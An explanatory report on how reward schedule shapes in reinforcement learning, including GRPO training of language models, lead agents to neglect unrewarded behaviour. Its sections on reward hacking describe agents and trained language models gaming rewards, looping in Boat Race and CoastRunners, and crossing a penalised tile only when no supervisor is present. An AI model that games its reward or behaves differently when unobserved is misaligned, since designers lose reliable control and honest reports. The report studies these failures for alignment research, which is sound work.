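# Linear and threshold rewards in reinforcement learning, and the neglect of unrewarded behaviour

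## How a reward schedule trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program acts, a rule turns the result into a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models, which are networks that generate text and code in response to a prompt.

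Every reward is based on something the designer can measure, called the *measured outcome*, such as the share of tests that a program passes or the score that a second network gives to an answer. The *reward schedule* is the rule that converts this outcome into reward. The reward can rise steadily with the outcome, jump at a pass mark, or rise and then level off.

People usually want more from a program than its designers measure. Someone who asks for code wants it to pass the tests and be readable. If the reward depends only on the tests, readability is an *unrewarded behaviour*, and training may erode it. The shape of the reward schedule could make this neglect worse or milder.

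### Policies, rewards and updates

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability to each possible action. Following a policy produces a sequence of situations and actions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along that sequence, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since both the policy and the world involve chance, what matters is the average over everything that might happen, the expected return:

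$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

An *optimal policy* is one that makes J as large as possible. These definitions are standard and follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Often the only reward comes at the end of the response, and then J is the average reward of the model's responses.

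The optimal policy depends only on the reward and the environment. The policy that training produces also depends on the model's initial behaviour and on the limited sample of its behaviour that the algorithm learns from, so it may be far from optimal.

Most of the algorithms used on language models take steps along a *policy gradient*. In its simplest form, for a prompt q and a response o from a network with parameters θ,

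$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The factor A(o), the *advantage*, measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Any property of a response, such as the readability of code, affects the update only through its connection with A.

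Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), for years the usual choice, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the critic and compared each answer with its siblings instead. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G answers to the same question, scores each, and computes

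$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer i then gets the advantage A_i. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. An update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can move the probabilities.

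The group has to be fairly large for the comparison to mean much. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for the reasoning models of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If all the answers in a group score alike, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong dealt with this by discarding such questions and sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. Other implementations keep them and, like *OR Else* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator to avoid a division by zero. (Dividing by the spread also affects different reward shapes differently, which matters later.)

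One more ingredient is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before training. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the price. This objective has a known solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(o|q)·exp(R(o)/β). It is the starting model, tilted towards reward. The penalty therefore protects unrewarded habits to some degree, because a habit that makes no difference to R costs something to abandon and earns nothing.

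The protection the penalty gives varies a great deal in practice. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited the pace of change more than the total distance. The DAPO team removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also switches it off.

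### The shapes

Write m for the measured outcome and R(m) for the reward. A *linear reward* rises by the same amount for each extra unit of m:

$$R(m)=am+b,\qquad a>0$$

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a clear example of a linear reward. An earlier model had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Raising that proportion from 70% to 80% earns as much as raising it from 90% to 100%. More commonly, the reward comes from a *reward model*, a trained network that scores outputs, and the score is used in the update unchanged. The reward is then linear in the score, but it may not be linear in the quality the score is meant to track.

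A *threshold reward* jumps at a set level c and is flat on either side:

$$R(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m\ge c\\ 0 & m<c\end{cases}$$

Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, can supply either a threshold or a linear reward. A designer who gives 1 when a program passes every test and 0 otherwise has set a threshold at 100%. Giving the share of tests passed would make the reward linear on the same outcome. For mathematics problems, the DAPO team gave 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and −1 for anything else. A schedule can also have more than one step, as in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, which uses −2 for a response with no answer in the required box, −1 for a wrong answer in the box and 1 for a correct one.

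DeepSeek and the DAPO team both chose rule-based correctness rewards for reasoning tasks because reward models are prone to *reward hacking*, in which training raises the reward while lowering what the designer wanted to increase. This reason concerns what to measure and does not by itself favour a threshold reward over a linear one.

A *saturating reward* rises with the outcome but levels off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied two versions. One is a cap, min(r, 5), which is linear up to a reward-model score of 5 and flat above it. The other passes the score through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), after subtracting the score of a reference response:

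$$R=\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

When the response is as good as the reference, the reward is 0.5 and the curve is at its steepest. Improving by one point from there adds about 0.23 to the reward, while going from four points above the reference to five adds about 0.011. Fu and colleagues wanted the reward to level off at high scores because they think that is where a reward model's score is most likely to diverge from real quality.

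*Piecewise-linear* schedules join straight segments with different slopes. A widely copied example is the length penalty from *DAPO*. With the paper's settings, the penalty is zero for responses up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens and stays there. A response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the window, loses 0.5. Training adds the penalty to the correctness reward, so a correct answer of 20,480 tokens nets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. *FLOORA* (2026) reuses the formula for a floor-plan model and notes that it gives no incentive for shorter answers. Answers of 2,000 and 16,000 tokens both incur no length penalty, so brevity is unrewarded across most of the range, even when a user would prefer the shorter answer.

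### Shape and strength

Doubling a linear reward leaves it linear but increases its *strength*, meaning how much the reward counts relative to everything else that shapes the policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that scaling every reward by the same positive constant never affects which policies are optimal in any environment.

Scaling the reward can still affect what training produces. In the KL-penalised solution above, the reward appears only as R/β, so doubling it has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Changing the reward's shape has a different effect, because it alters the *relative* size of the gaps between outcomes. For example, suppose two responses score 4 and 5 points above the reference and are equally likely at the start, with β = 0.1. The optimal policy favours the better one by a factor of e^10, about 22,000,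 under the raw score, but only by about 1.12 under the sigmoid. A larger multiplier on the sigmoid could restore the first ratio, but it would also exaggerate every gap between lower scores.

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The KL term is outside this calculation, so its weight relative to the reward doesn't change either. A designer using GRPO therefore controls the strength of the reward's effect mostly through β, the learning rate, the number of steps and, when a reward has several terms, their relative weights. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reduces one such weight when it applies the DAPO length penalty to tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *DAPO*, the rewards for right and wrong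 answers differ by 2, so the maximum penalty of 1 is half the difference. The same penalty would equal the full difference in the 2026 paper, which therefore halves it.

A fair comparison of linear and threshold rewards should hold their strength fixed, but giving both the same range, 0 to 1, does not always achieve this. If a model's programs all pass between 40% and 60% of their tests, the linear reward varies by 0.2 while a threshold reward at 50% varies by 1. An experimenter could instead match the spread of rewards under the starting policy, or compare models that have moved equally far from that policy. These methods can give different results, so the experimenter has to state which one they used.

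Comparisons also go wrong when the contents of the reward change along with its shape. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained a model on school mathematics with a "hard" reward for exact answers and with a "continuous" one. The continuous reward gives partial credit for near misses, but it also rewards fluency, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and consistency. Any difference between the two models could come from those added terms.

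The result of comparing two reward shapes may not carry over to another training setup. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. They ranked the rewards by how well the trained agents did on the true task, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and ranked them again. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. Training an agent in a grid world is very different from training a language model, but the finding is a good reason to distrust a comparison run in only one configuration.

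### When shape alone changes the best choice

Suppose an agent has two options. The safe one always yields an outcome of 0.6. The gamble yields 0.2 or 0.9 with equal chance, for a mean of 0.55. The expected reward of each depends on the schedule:

| Schedule | Safe option | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, R = m | 0.60 | 0.55 | Safe |
| Linear, doubled | 1.20 | 1.10 | Safe |
| Threshold at 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | Gamble |
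| Threshold at 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | Safe |
| Capped at 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Safe |

With the threshold at 0.8, the safe option never earns anything, so the gamble is better because it has an even chance of reaching the threshold. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change which option is better, so the safe option stays ahead under the linear reward and the gamble stays ahead under the threshold reward. The threshold reward favours the gamble only if the threshold is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.9. At 0.6 or below, the safe option is at least as good, and above 0.9 neither option earns anything.

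The table shows the best choice, but not whether a model will learn to make it in training. If the threshold is 0.8 and a model picks the safe option in all 16 of its samples, every reward is zero. Every advantage is then zero too, so the model keeps picking the safe option.

The reversal can occur only when outcomes are uncertain or rewards are added up over several choices. If the agent chose once and each option led to one certain outcome, a schedule that never falls as m rises could create ties but could not rank a worse outcome above a better one. Once outcomes are uncertain, knowing which outcomes are better is not enough to rank the options. The ranking depends on the average of R(m), which for a curved or stepped R can differ from R applied to the average of m. Only a linear schedule makes the two equal for every possible gamble. Skalse and colleagues build on classical expected utility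 theory to prove the general version for sequential problems. They show that multiplying the return by a positive factor and adding a constant leaves preferences between gambles unchanged, and that no other transformation of the return does so.

Adding rewards across tasks has the same effect, even when no chance is involved. Under a linear reward, an agent that scores 0.5 on each of two tasks earns 1.0 in total, and one that scores 0.9 and 0 earns 0.9. With a threshold at 0.8 on each task, the first agent earns 0 and the second earns 1. People easily overlook this. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward for the grid world, 53% wrote one whose optimal policy departed from the task. The researchers attribute this partly to the experts' habit of treating the reward as a grade on each step, when the algorithm maximises the sum.

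### Two notions with similar names

In this report, a reward schedule sets *how much* reward a given outcome brings. In psychology, "schedules of reinforcement" set *when* an animal gets its reward, such as after every tenth peck at a key or for the first peck after a minute has passed. B. F. Skinner and Charles Ferster studied these schedules and published a book of that title in 1957.

*Potential-based shaping* is closer to a change of shape, and easier to confuse with one. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but this can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must travel along a line of positions to a goal with a reward of 100, where each move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1.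 The bicycle can then earn 1 per round trip by moving back and forth forever, which eventually adds up to more than it would earn by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle similarly learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each move from s to s′

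$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line and no discounting, a forward step earns a bonus of 3 and a backward step a bonus of −3, so the total reward for a round trip is still −2. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel along any path, and over an unlimited horizon with discounting and bounded potentials, the total bonus is −Φ of the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the optimal policies do not change. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, single moves around a loop may still carry a positive bonus, but no policy can raise the discounted sum by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive linear rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

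Bending the schedule is such a change, because it replaces m with R(m) rather than adding a difference of potentials. For a language model that answers one prompt and gets one score, potential-based shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which cannot turn a linear schedule into a threshold. The formula of Fu and colleagues combines the two operations. It subtracts the reference score r_ref, a constant shift for each prompt that would by itself leave the best policy unchanged, and then applies a sigmoid, which is not guaranteed to do so. Fu and colleagues nonetheless call the whole transformation "reward shaping", and the DAPO team uses the phrase for its length penalty, though the 1999 theorem covers neither. A bent schedule may still have the same optimal policy as the straight one in a particular environment, but this has to be checked case by case.

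## What counts as neglecting a behaviour

*Neglect* is a shortfall, measured against a stated baseline, in a behaviour that people value but training does not reward. Unreadable code does not by itself show that a model has neglected readability. The code may have been just as unreadable before training, or the reward may have included points for readability that the model never learned to earn.

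A behaviour is unrewarded when doing more of it, or doing it better, brings no extra reward. The reward may leave the behaviour out entirely, as a test-based reward leaves out a program's readability and a reward for correct answers gives a language model nothing for answering "I don't know". A behaviour can also be unrewarded only at some levels. If a program must pass 80% of its tests to earn the reward, going from 75% to 80% earns the full reward, while going from 20% to 60%, or from 85% to 95%, earns nothing extra.

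Let B(π) be the average amount of the valued behaviour under policy π, on whatever scale the evaluator chooses, and let B₀ be the amount at the baseline. The policy neglects the behaviour if B(π) is less than B₀, and the amount of neglect is B₀ − B(π). The choice of B₀ can therefore change whether a policy counts as neglecting the behaviour.

### Three baselines

The easiest baseline to measure is the starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a baseline of this kind to define reward hacking. Their proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Comparison with the starting policy cannot show that a behaviour is missing if the model never did it.

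A more demanding baseline is the behaviour the designer would have chosen. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made this measurable in *AI Safety Gridworlds* by building small grid worlds with two scores. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures how well it does what the designers want. Outside these grid worlds, as they point out, the performance function exists only implicitly, in the designer's wishes. Using this baseline also means blaming the reward for failures that may come from the learning algorithm.

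An experimenter can isolate the reward's contribution by training the same agent under another reward schedule and comparing the results. This requires a second training run and measures neglect only relative to the other schedule. If both schedules make the agent's output equally unreadable, the comparison shows no neglect.

These baselines can be far apart, as in Boat Race, one of the grid worlds. The agent should sail clockwise around a small track. It earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 on every step. The hidden score is clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement. The reward is flawed because stepping on and off a single arrow tile earns as much as sailing laps.

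In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grid worlds into text and used GRPO to train four language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average hidden score of about −23 in Boat Race, so it moved mostly the wrong way. After training, it stepped back and forth on one tile and had a hidden score of about 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the task and scored 48.

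The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 23 points over its starting policy but fell almost 50 points short of what the designers wanted. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* would not count this as reward hacking, because the true score went up, even though the trained model uses the trick that Leike and colleagues built the environment to expose. Çağatan and Zhao write that reinforcement learning "fails to improve" hidden performance, but their before-and-after figures show that hidden performance did improve here, though the model did not reach the intended behaviour.

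That study did not train the language models on the hidden score, so the remaining comparison is missing. The nearest substitute is *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), which trained small networks on Boat Race's hidden score. All ten learned to follow the track. This suggests that following the track is easy to learn when it is rewarded. However, the agents and the outcome that the reward measured both differed from those in the language-model study, and the result is not evidence about the shape of the reward schedule.

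The measure of the behaviour can also mislead. In a grid world about shutdown, where the designers want the agent to accept interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41, close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, so despite its high score it was not accepting interruption in any sense the designers would care about.

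### Four kinds of neglect

A shortfall can arise in four ways, and each should respond to a different change in training.

| Kind | What happens | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Effort or capacity moves to something that pays | More time or capacity, or lower pay for the competing outcome |
| Stopping at a threshold | The model reaches the pass mark and improves no further, although people want more | A higher threshold, or a linear reward |
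| No progress below a threshold | The pass mark is so far away that no attempt earns anything | A lower threshold, or partial credit |
| Drift | The behaviour changes although the reward neither favours nor penalises it | A stronger KL penalty |

The best-known example of crowding out comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each circle so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

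The designers valued finishing the race but did not reward it, so the definition applies. The shortfall was the whole race compared with what the designers intended, but there was probably none compared with an untrained agent pressing buttons at random, which would hardly ever finish either. The case counts as crowding out because circling earned more than completing the course normally, so time spent racing would have lowered the agent's score. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, in the sense of the 1999 theorem on potentials. That description fits, except that the game had no direct reward for finishing that the points could have distorted.

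The competing behaviour need not earn much more reward. In the grid world Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest path crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The designers want the agent to take the longer path every time, so the hidden score subtracts 30 for every crossing, supervised or not. When no supervisor is present, an agent that takes the longer path loses only a few more points for the extra steps.

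Çağatan and Zhao report visible and hidden scores of about 25 and 10 for two of their three runs with the 7-billion model, and about 40 and 25 for the 14-billion model, whose training had not yet converged. Only unsupervised crossings separate the two scores, at 30 points each, so the difference of about 15 in both cases means that the models made such crossings in about half of all episodes, or nearly every unsupervised one. A model that always crossed the tile would have a visible score of at most 50 − 15 = 35, so the larger model must also have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes, where avoiding it was rewarded, while neglecting to do so where it wasn't. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) translates this environment into a compliance review in which an agent can exploit the auditor's absence.

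A threshold reward can lead a model to neglect a behaviour even when no other activity competes with it. Suppose a model's programs pass between 30% and 50% of their tests. If the reward requires 100%, every sample earns 0, and if it requires only 20%, every sample earns 1. GRPO learns nothing in either case, because a program that passes 50% of its tests earns the same reward as one that passes 30%. Lowering the threshold would fix the first case, and raising it would fix the second.

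Boat Race is closest to drift. In the 50-step episodes that Çağatan and Zhao used, stepping on and off one tile can earn at most 25. Their trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 this way, and the larger model that sailed laps earned 24. The two habits therefore earned almost the same reward, and training reinforced the one the models happened to find. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never sampled a policy that completed laps, so GRPO could not compare the back-and-forth movement with one.

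Huang and colleagues show how far behaviour can drift under such a reward. They took their ten track-following networks and changed the weights step by step, keeping the visible reward steady while making the behaviour as different as possible. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, with no net progress around the track. These policies were close to well-behaved ones and earned similar reward. But the search deliberately looked for different behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such policies.

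### Reward hacking

Neglect often accompanies reward hacking, but each can occur without the other. The clearest way to see this is through a formal definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

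where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. One reward ranks π′ higher and the other ranks π higher. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises one return can never lower the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, the reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's values, because any choice of rooms that gets more reward is worth at least as much to the owner. Yet the robot can get the maximum reward while leaving the kitchen dirty, so a behaviour can be neglected even when reward hacking is impossible.

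Reward hacking can also occur without neglect. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot's reward is 1 for each. If the robot switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, its reward rises from 1 to 2 while the value to the owner falls from 3 to 2.5. This isn't neglect as defined here, because the robot is rewarded for a clean kitchen, although too little.

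The first example depends on the robot never acting at random. One robot might clean only the attic, with a 60% chance, while another cleans the attic with a 50% chance and always cleans the kitchen. The first earns more reward (0.6 against 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

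The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two other policies throughout. Suppose neither reward is constant and the two never conflict. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and mixing these two produces every return in between. Take any policy π. It does as well under the first reward as a mixture with weight α on the best policy, and as well under the second as a mixture with weight β. If α were smaller than β, a mixture with a weight halfway between them would beat π under the first reward and lose to π under the second, which is a conflict. The same argument rules out α larger than β. The two weights are therefore equal for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies the same way.

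The result also holds among only those policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are almost deterministic, but it does not hold for a finite list of policies. For any reward and any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some second reward ranks them differently without ever conflicting with the first. Skalse and colleagues also show that a step function can conflict with the smooth curve it appears to simplify. This happens when an agent can either stay where it is or take an even gamble between two other positions, much like the earlier comparison of a safe option with a gamble.

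A reward that ignores a valued behaviour usually ranks some policies differently from the designer, and it isn't constant, so the theorem implies that a conflict exists somewhere, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts conflicts that training is unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low reward and a high true value, but training a robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as the less strict of the two. That definition requires the optimised policy to have a lower true value than a base policy, so the existence of a conflict is not enough.

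### Side effects and forgetting

A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes while pursuing something else, such as a robot breaking a vase on the way to its destination. Leike and colleagues built a grid world in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shorter path pushes the box into a position from which the agent cannot move it back. The visible reward does not depend on the box, but the hidden score subtracts up to 10 for leaving it there.

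One could call this neglect of care for the box. But side effects differ from neglect in what the agent's behaviour is compared with. Researchers usually measure side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A robot that never moves has no side effects on this measure, but it neglects everything people wanted it to do.

Researchers who work on side effects often build the baseline into a penalty, so a poor choice of baseline changes the agent's incentives. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent penalised for departing from the outcome of doing nothing might finish its task and then restore that outcome. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this *offsetting* and treats it as one of several bad incentives that a poor baseline can create. A baseline used only to measure neglect carries no such risk, because it never enters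 the reward.

Neglect concerns what a model does, whereas forgetting is a loss of ability. An agent that learns to swim and then to climb may lose the ability to swim while learning to climb, even if it needs both skills to earn its reward. Asking for the behaviour directly can help distinguish neglect from forgetting. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so it was evidently capable of some of the missing progress. If a trained model performs a behaviour well as soon as someone asks for it, the model hasn't forgotten how to do it.

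### Necessary steps that earn nothing

The definition is hardest to apply to behaviours that earn nothing themselves but that an agent needs to earn reward. *Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos et al., 2024) describes a grid world where coloured laser beams block the way to the exit. An agent can block a beam of its own colour to let the others pass, but dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns 1, dying loses 1, and getting past a laser earns nothing. The agents learned to coordinate perfectly but could not get past these bottlenecks.

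Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define the problem formally in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They represent the environment as a graph in which positions are points and moves are arrows. A *bottleneck* is a smallest set of moves whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. A bottleneck has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of those moves earns more than the background reward. They trained agents with five algorithms, including two that look for subgoals. None of the algorithms solved the laser world, but all five did when the researchers added a reward for crossing each laser.

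The added reward was potential-based, designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The best policy crossed the lasers under both rewards, but the agents learned to cross them under only one. Crossing a laser is therefore rewarded if the agent goes on to the exit, but "unrewarded" if the agent is a beginner that wanders about on the other side until time runs out. In this case, progress earns no reward until the agent reaches a distant threshold, and the neglect appears in the policy that training produces rather than in the policy that the reward makes optimal.

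In a smaller version of the laser world, Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed the added reward by up to four steps after each crossing. The agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter, although the total number of rewards stayed the same. They also found that the frequency of rewards is a poor guide to difficulty. When they removed some unrewarded moves from another grid, a larger share of moves earned a reward, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often.

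An agent can also fail at something that the reward clearly favours. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and earned a bonus for relieving three internal "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents also had a button that relieved all three needs at once. Agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for those without it.

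The agents could earn more by doing the task than by pressing the button. The button's bonus totals at most 0.75 per episode, and on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned more than that in total. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, but with a penalty of 0.1 per press they learned the task in every run. Since reaching the goal was rewarded throughout, not reaching it is a failure of learning rather than neglect.

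The steps towards the goal are harder to classify. Picking up the key normally relieves a need and earns a bonus, but just after the agent presses the button, it has almost no need left to relieve, so its own action makes a rewarded step nearly unrewarded. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no bonus, which were never rewarded for these steps, learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with both the bonus and the button learned it in 1 of 20.

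## Why paying for ever more of one thing takes effort from the rest

Crowding out has the most developed theory of the four kinds of neglect, and that theory began in economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of the output and pay for it. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure.

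In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom built, the opponents can be right. A worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The wage is am + b, where m is the measured performance, so it is a linear reward and a is its strength. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise the expected wage minus the personal cost of the work. If the worker does some of each task and doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the employer is

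$$a=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra unit of measured work and of unmeasured work. C₂₂ is the rate at which unmeasured work becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it becomes harder as the worker does more measured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The best rate of pay for measured work is its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of measured work is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work worth 12 per unit, the best rate is 4. If the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is 10.

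The best rate can even be zero. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and wants the job finished on time, which is easy to measure, and done with attention to detail, which is hard to measure. The contractor can switch freely between the two and is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Under a fixed price, the contractor does not care how to divide those hours and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for speed, the contractor earns most by putting every hour into speed, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. This result depends on the contractor having no preference between the tasks. A contractor who took some pride in careful work would ignore a small enough bonus.

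The wage is linear throughout, so these results concern the strength of the reward, not its shape. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify the linear form with their earlier finding that a linear wage is optimal for a worker who can adjust effort continuously while watching the results accumulate.

A fixed wage also has no useful counterpart in reinforcement learning. An employee on a fixed wage still has skills and some willingness to use them, but a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every response. Giving it such a reward is equivalent to leaving it untrained on that task.

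Applied to reinforcement learning, the crowding-out argument has five premises:

1. People value several qualities in what the model does.
2. The reward depends on only some of those qualities.
3. The qualities compete for a limited resource, so more of one eventually means less of another.
4. The reward keeps rising as the measured outcome rises.
5. Training finds a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward.

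If all five hold, training takes resources away from the unrewarded qualities for as long as the rewarded ones can use them.

### Where the unrewarded qualities end up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved theorems from these premises. They describe the state of the world by L numbers called attributes, each of which people value. People's utility U is *strictly increasing* in every attribute, so any rise in an attribute, however small, raises U. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

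A robot then changes the world gradually to raise a *proxy utility*, which depends on fewer than L attributes and is strictly increasing in each of them. It continues until the proxy can go no higher. By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a system that recommends online content has a proxy that includes ad revenue but not diversity, and that diversity is still above its minimum in the final state. The constraint function C is strictly increasing in diversity, so lowering diversity slightly leaves room to raise ad revenue. Doing so raises the proxy, which is strictly increasing in ad revenue and does not depend on diversity. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the state was final.

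The argument needs both uses of "strictly increasing". If C did not depend on diversity, cutting diversity would free no room. If the proxy were flat in ad revenue above some level, the robot would gain nothing there by using the freed room. A linear reward makes the extra room worth using as long as the measured outcome can still rise, but a threshold reward may not. The share of tests passed cannot exceed 100%, so once a model's programs pass every test, even a linear reward gives the model no reason to take more effort from readability.

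In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth notes that the proof does not require people's utility to be increasing. Theorem 1 therefore concerns only neglect and leaves open whether people end up worse off overall.

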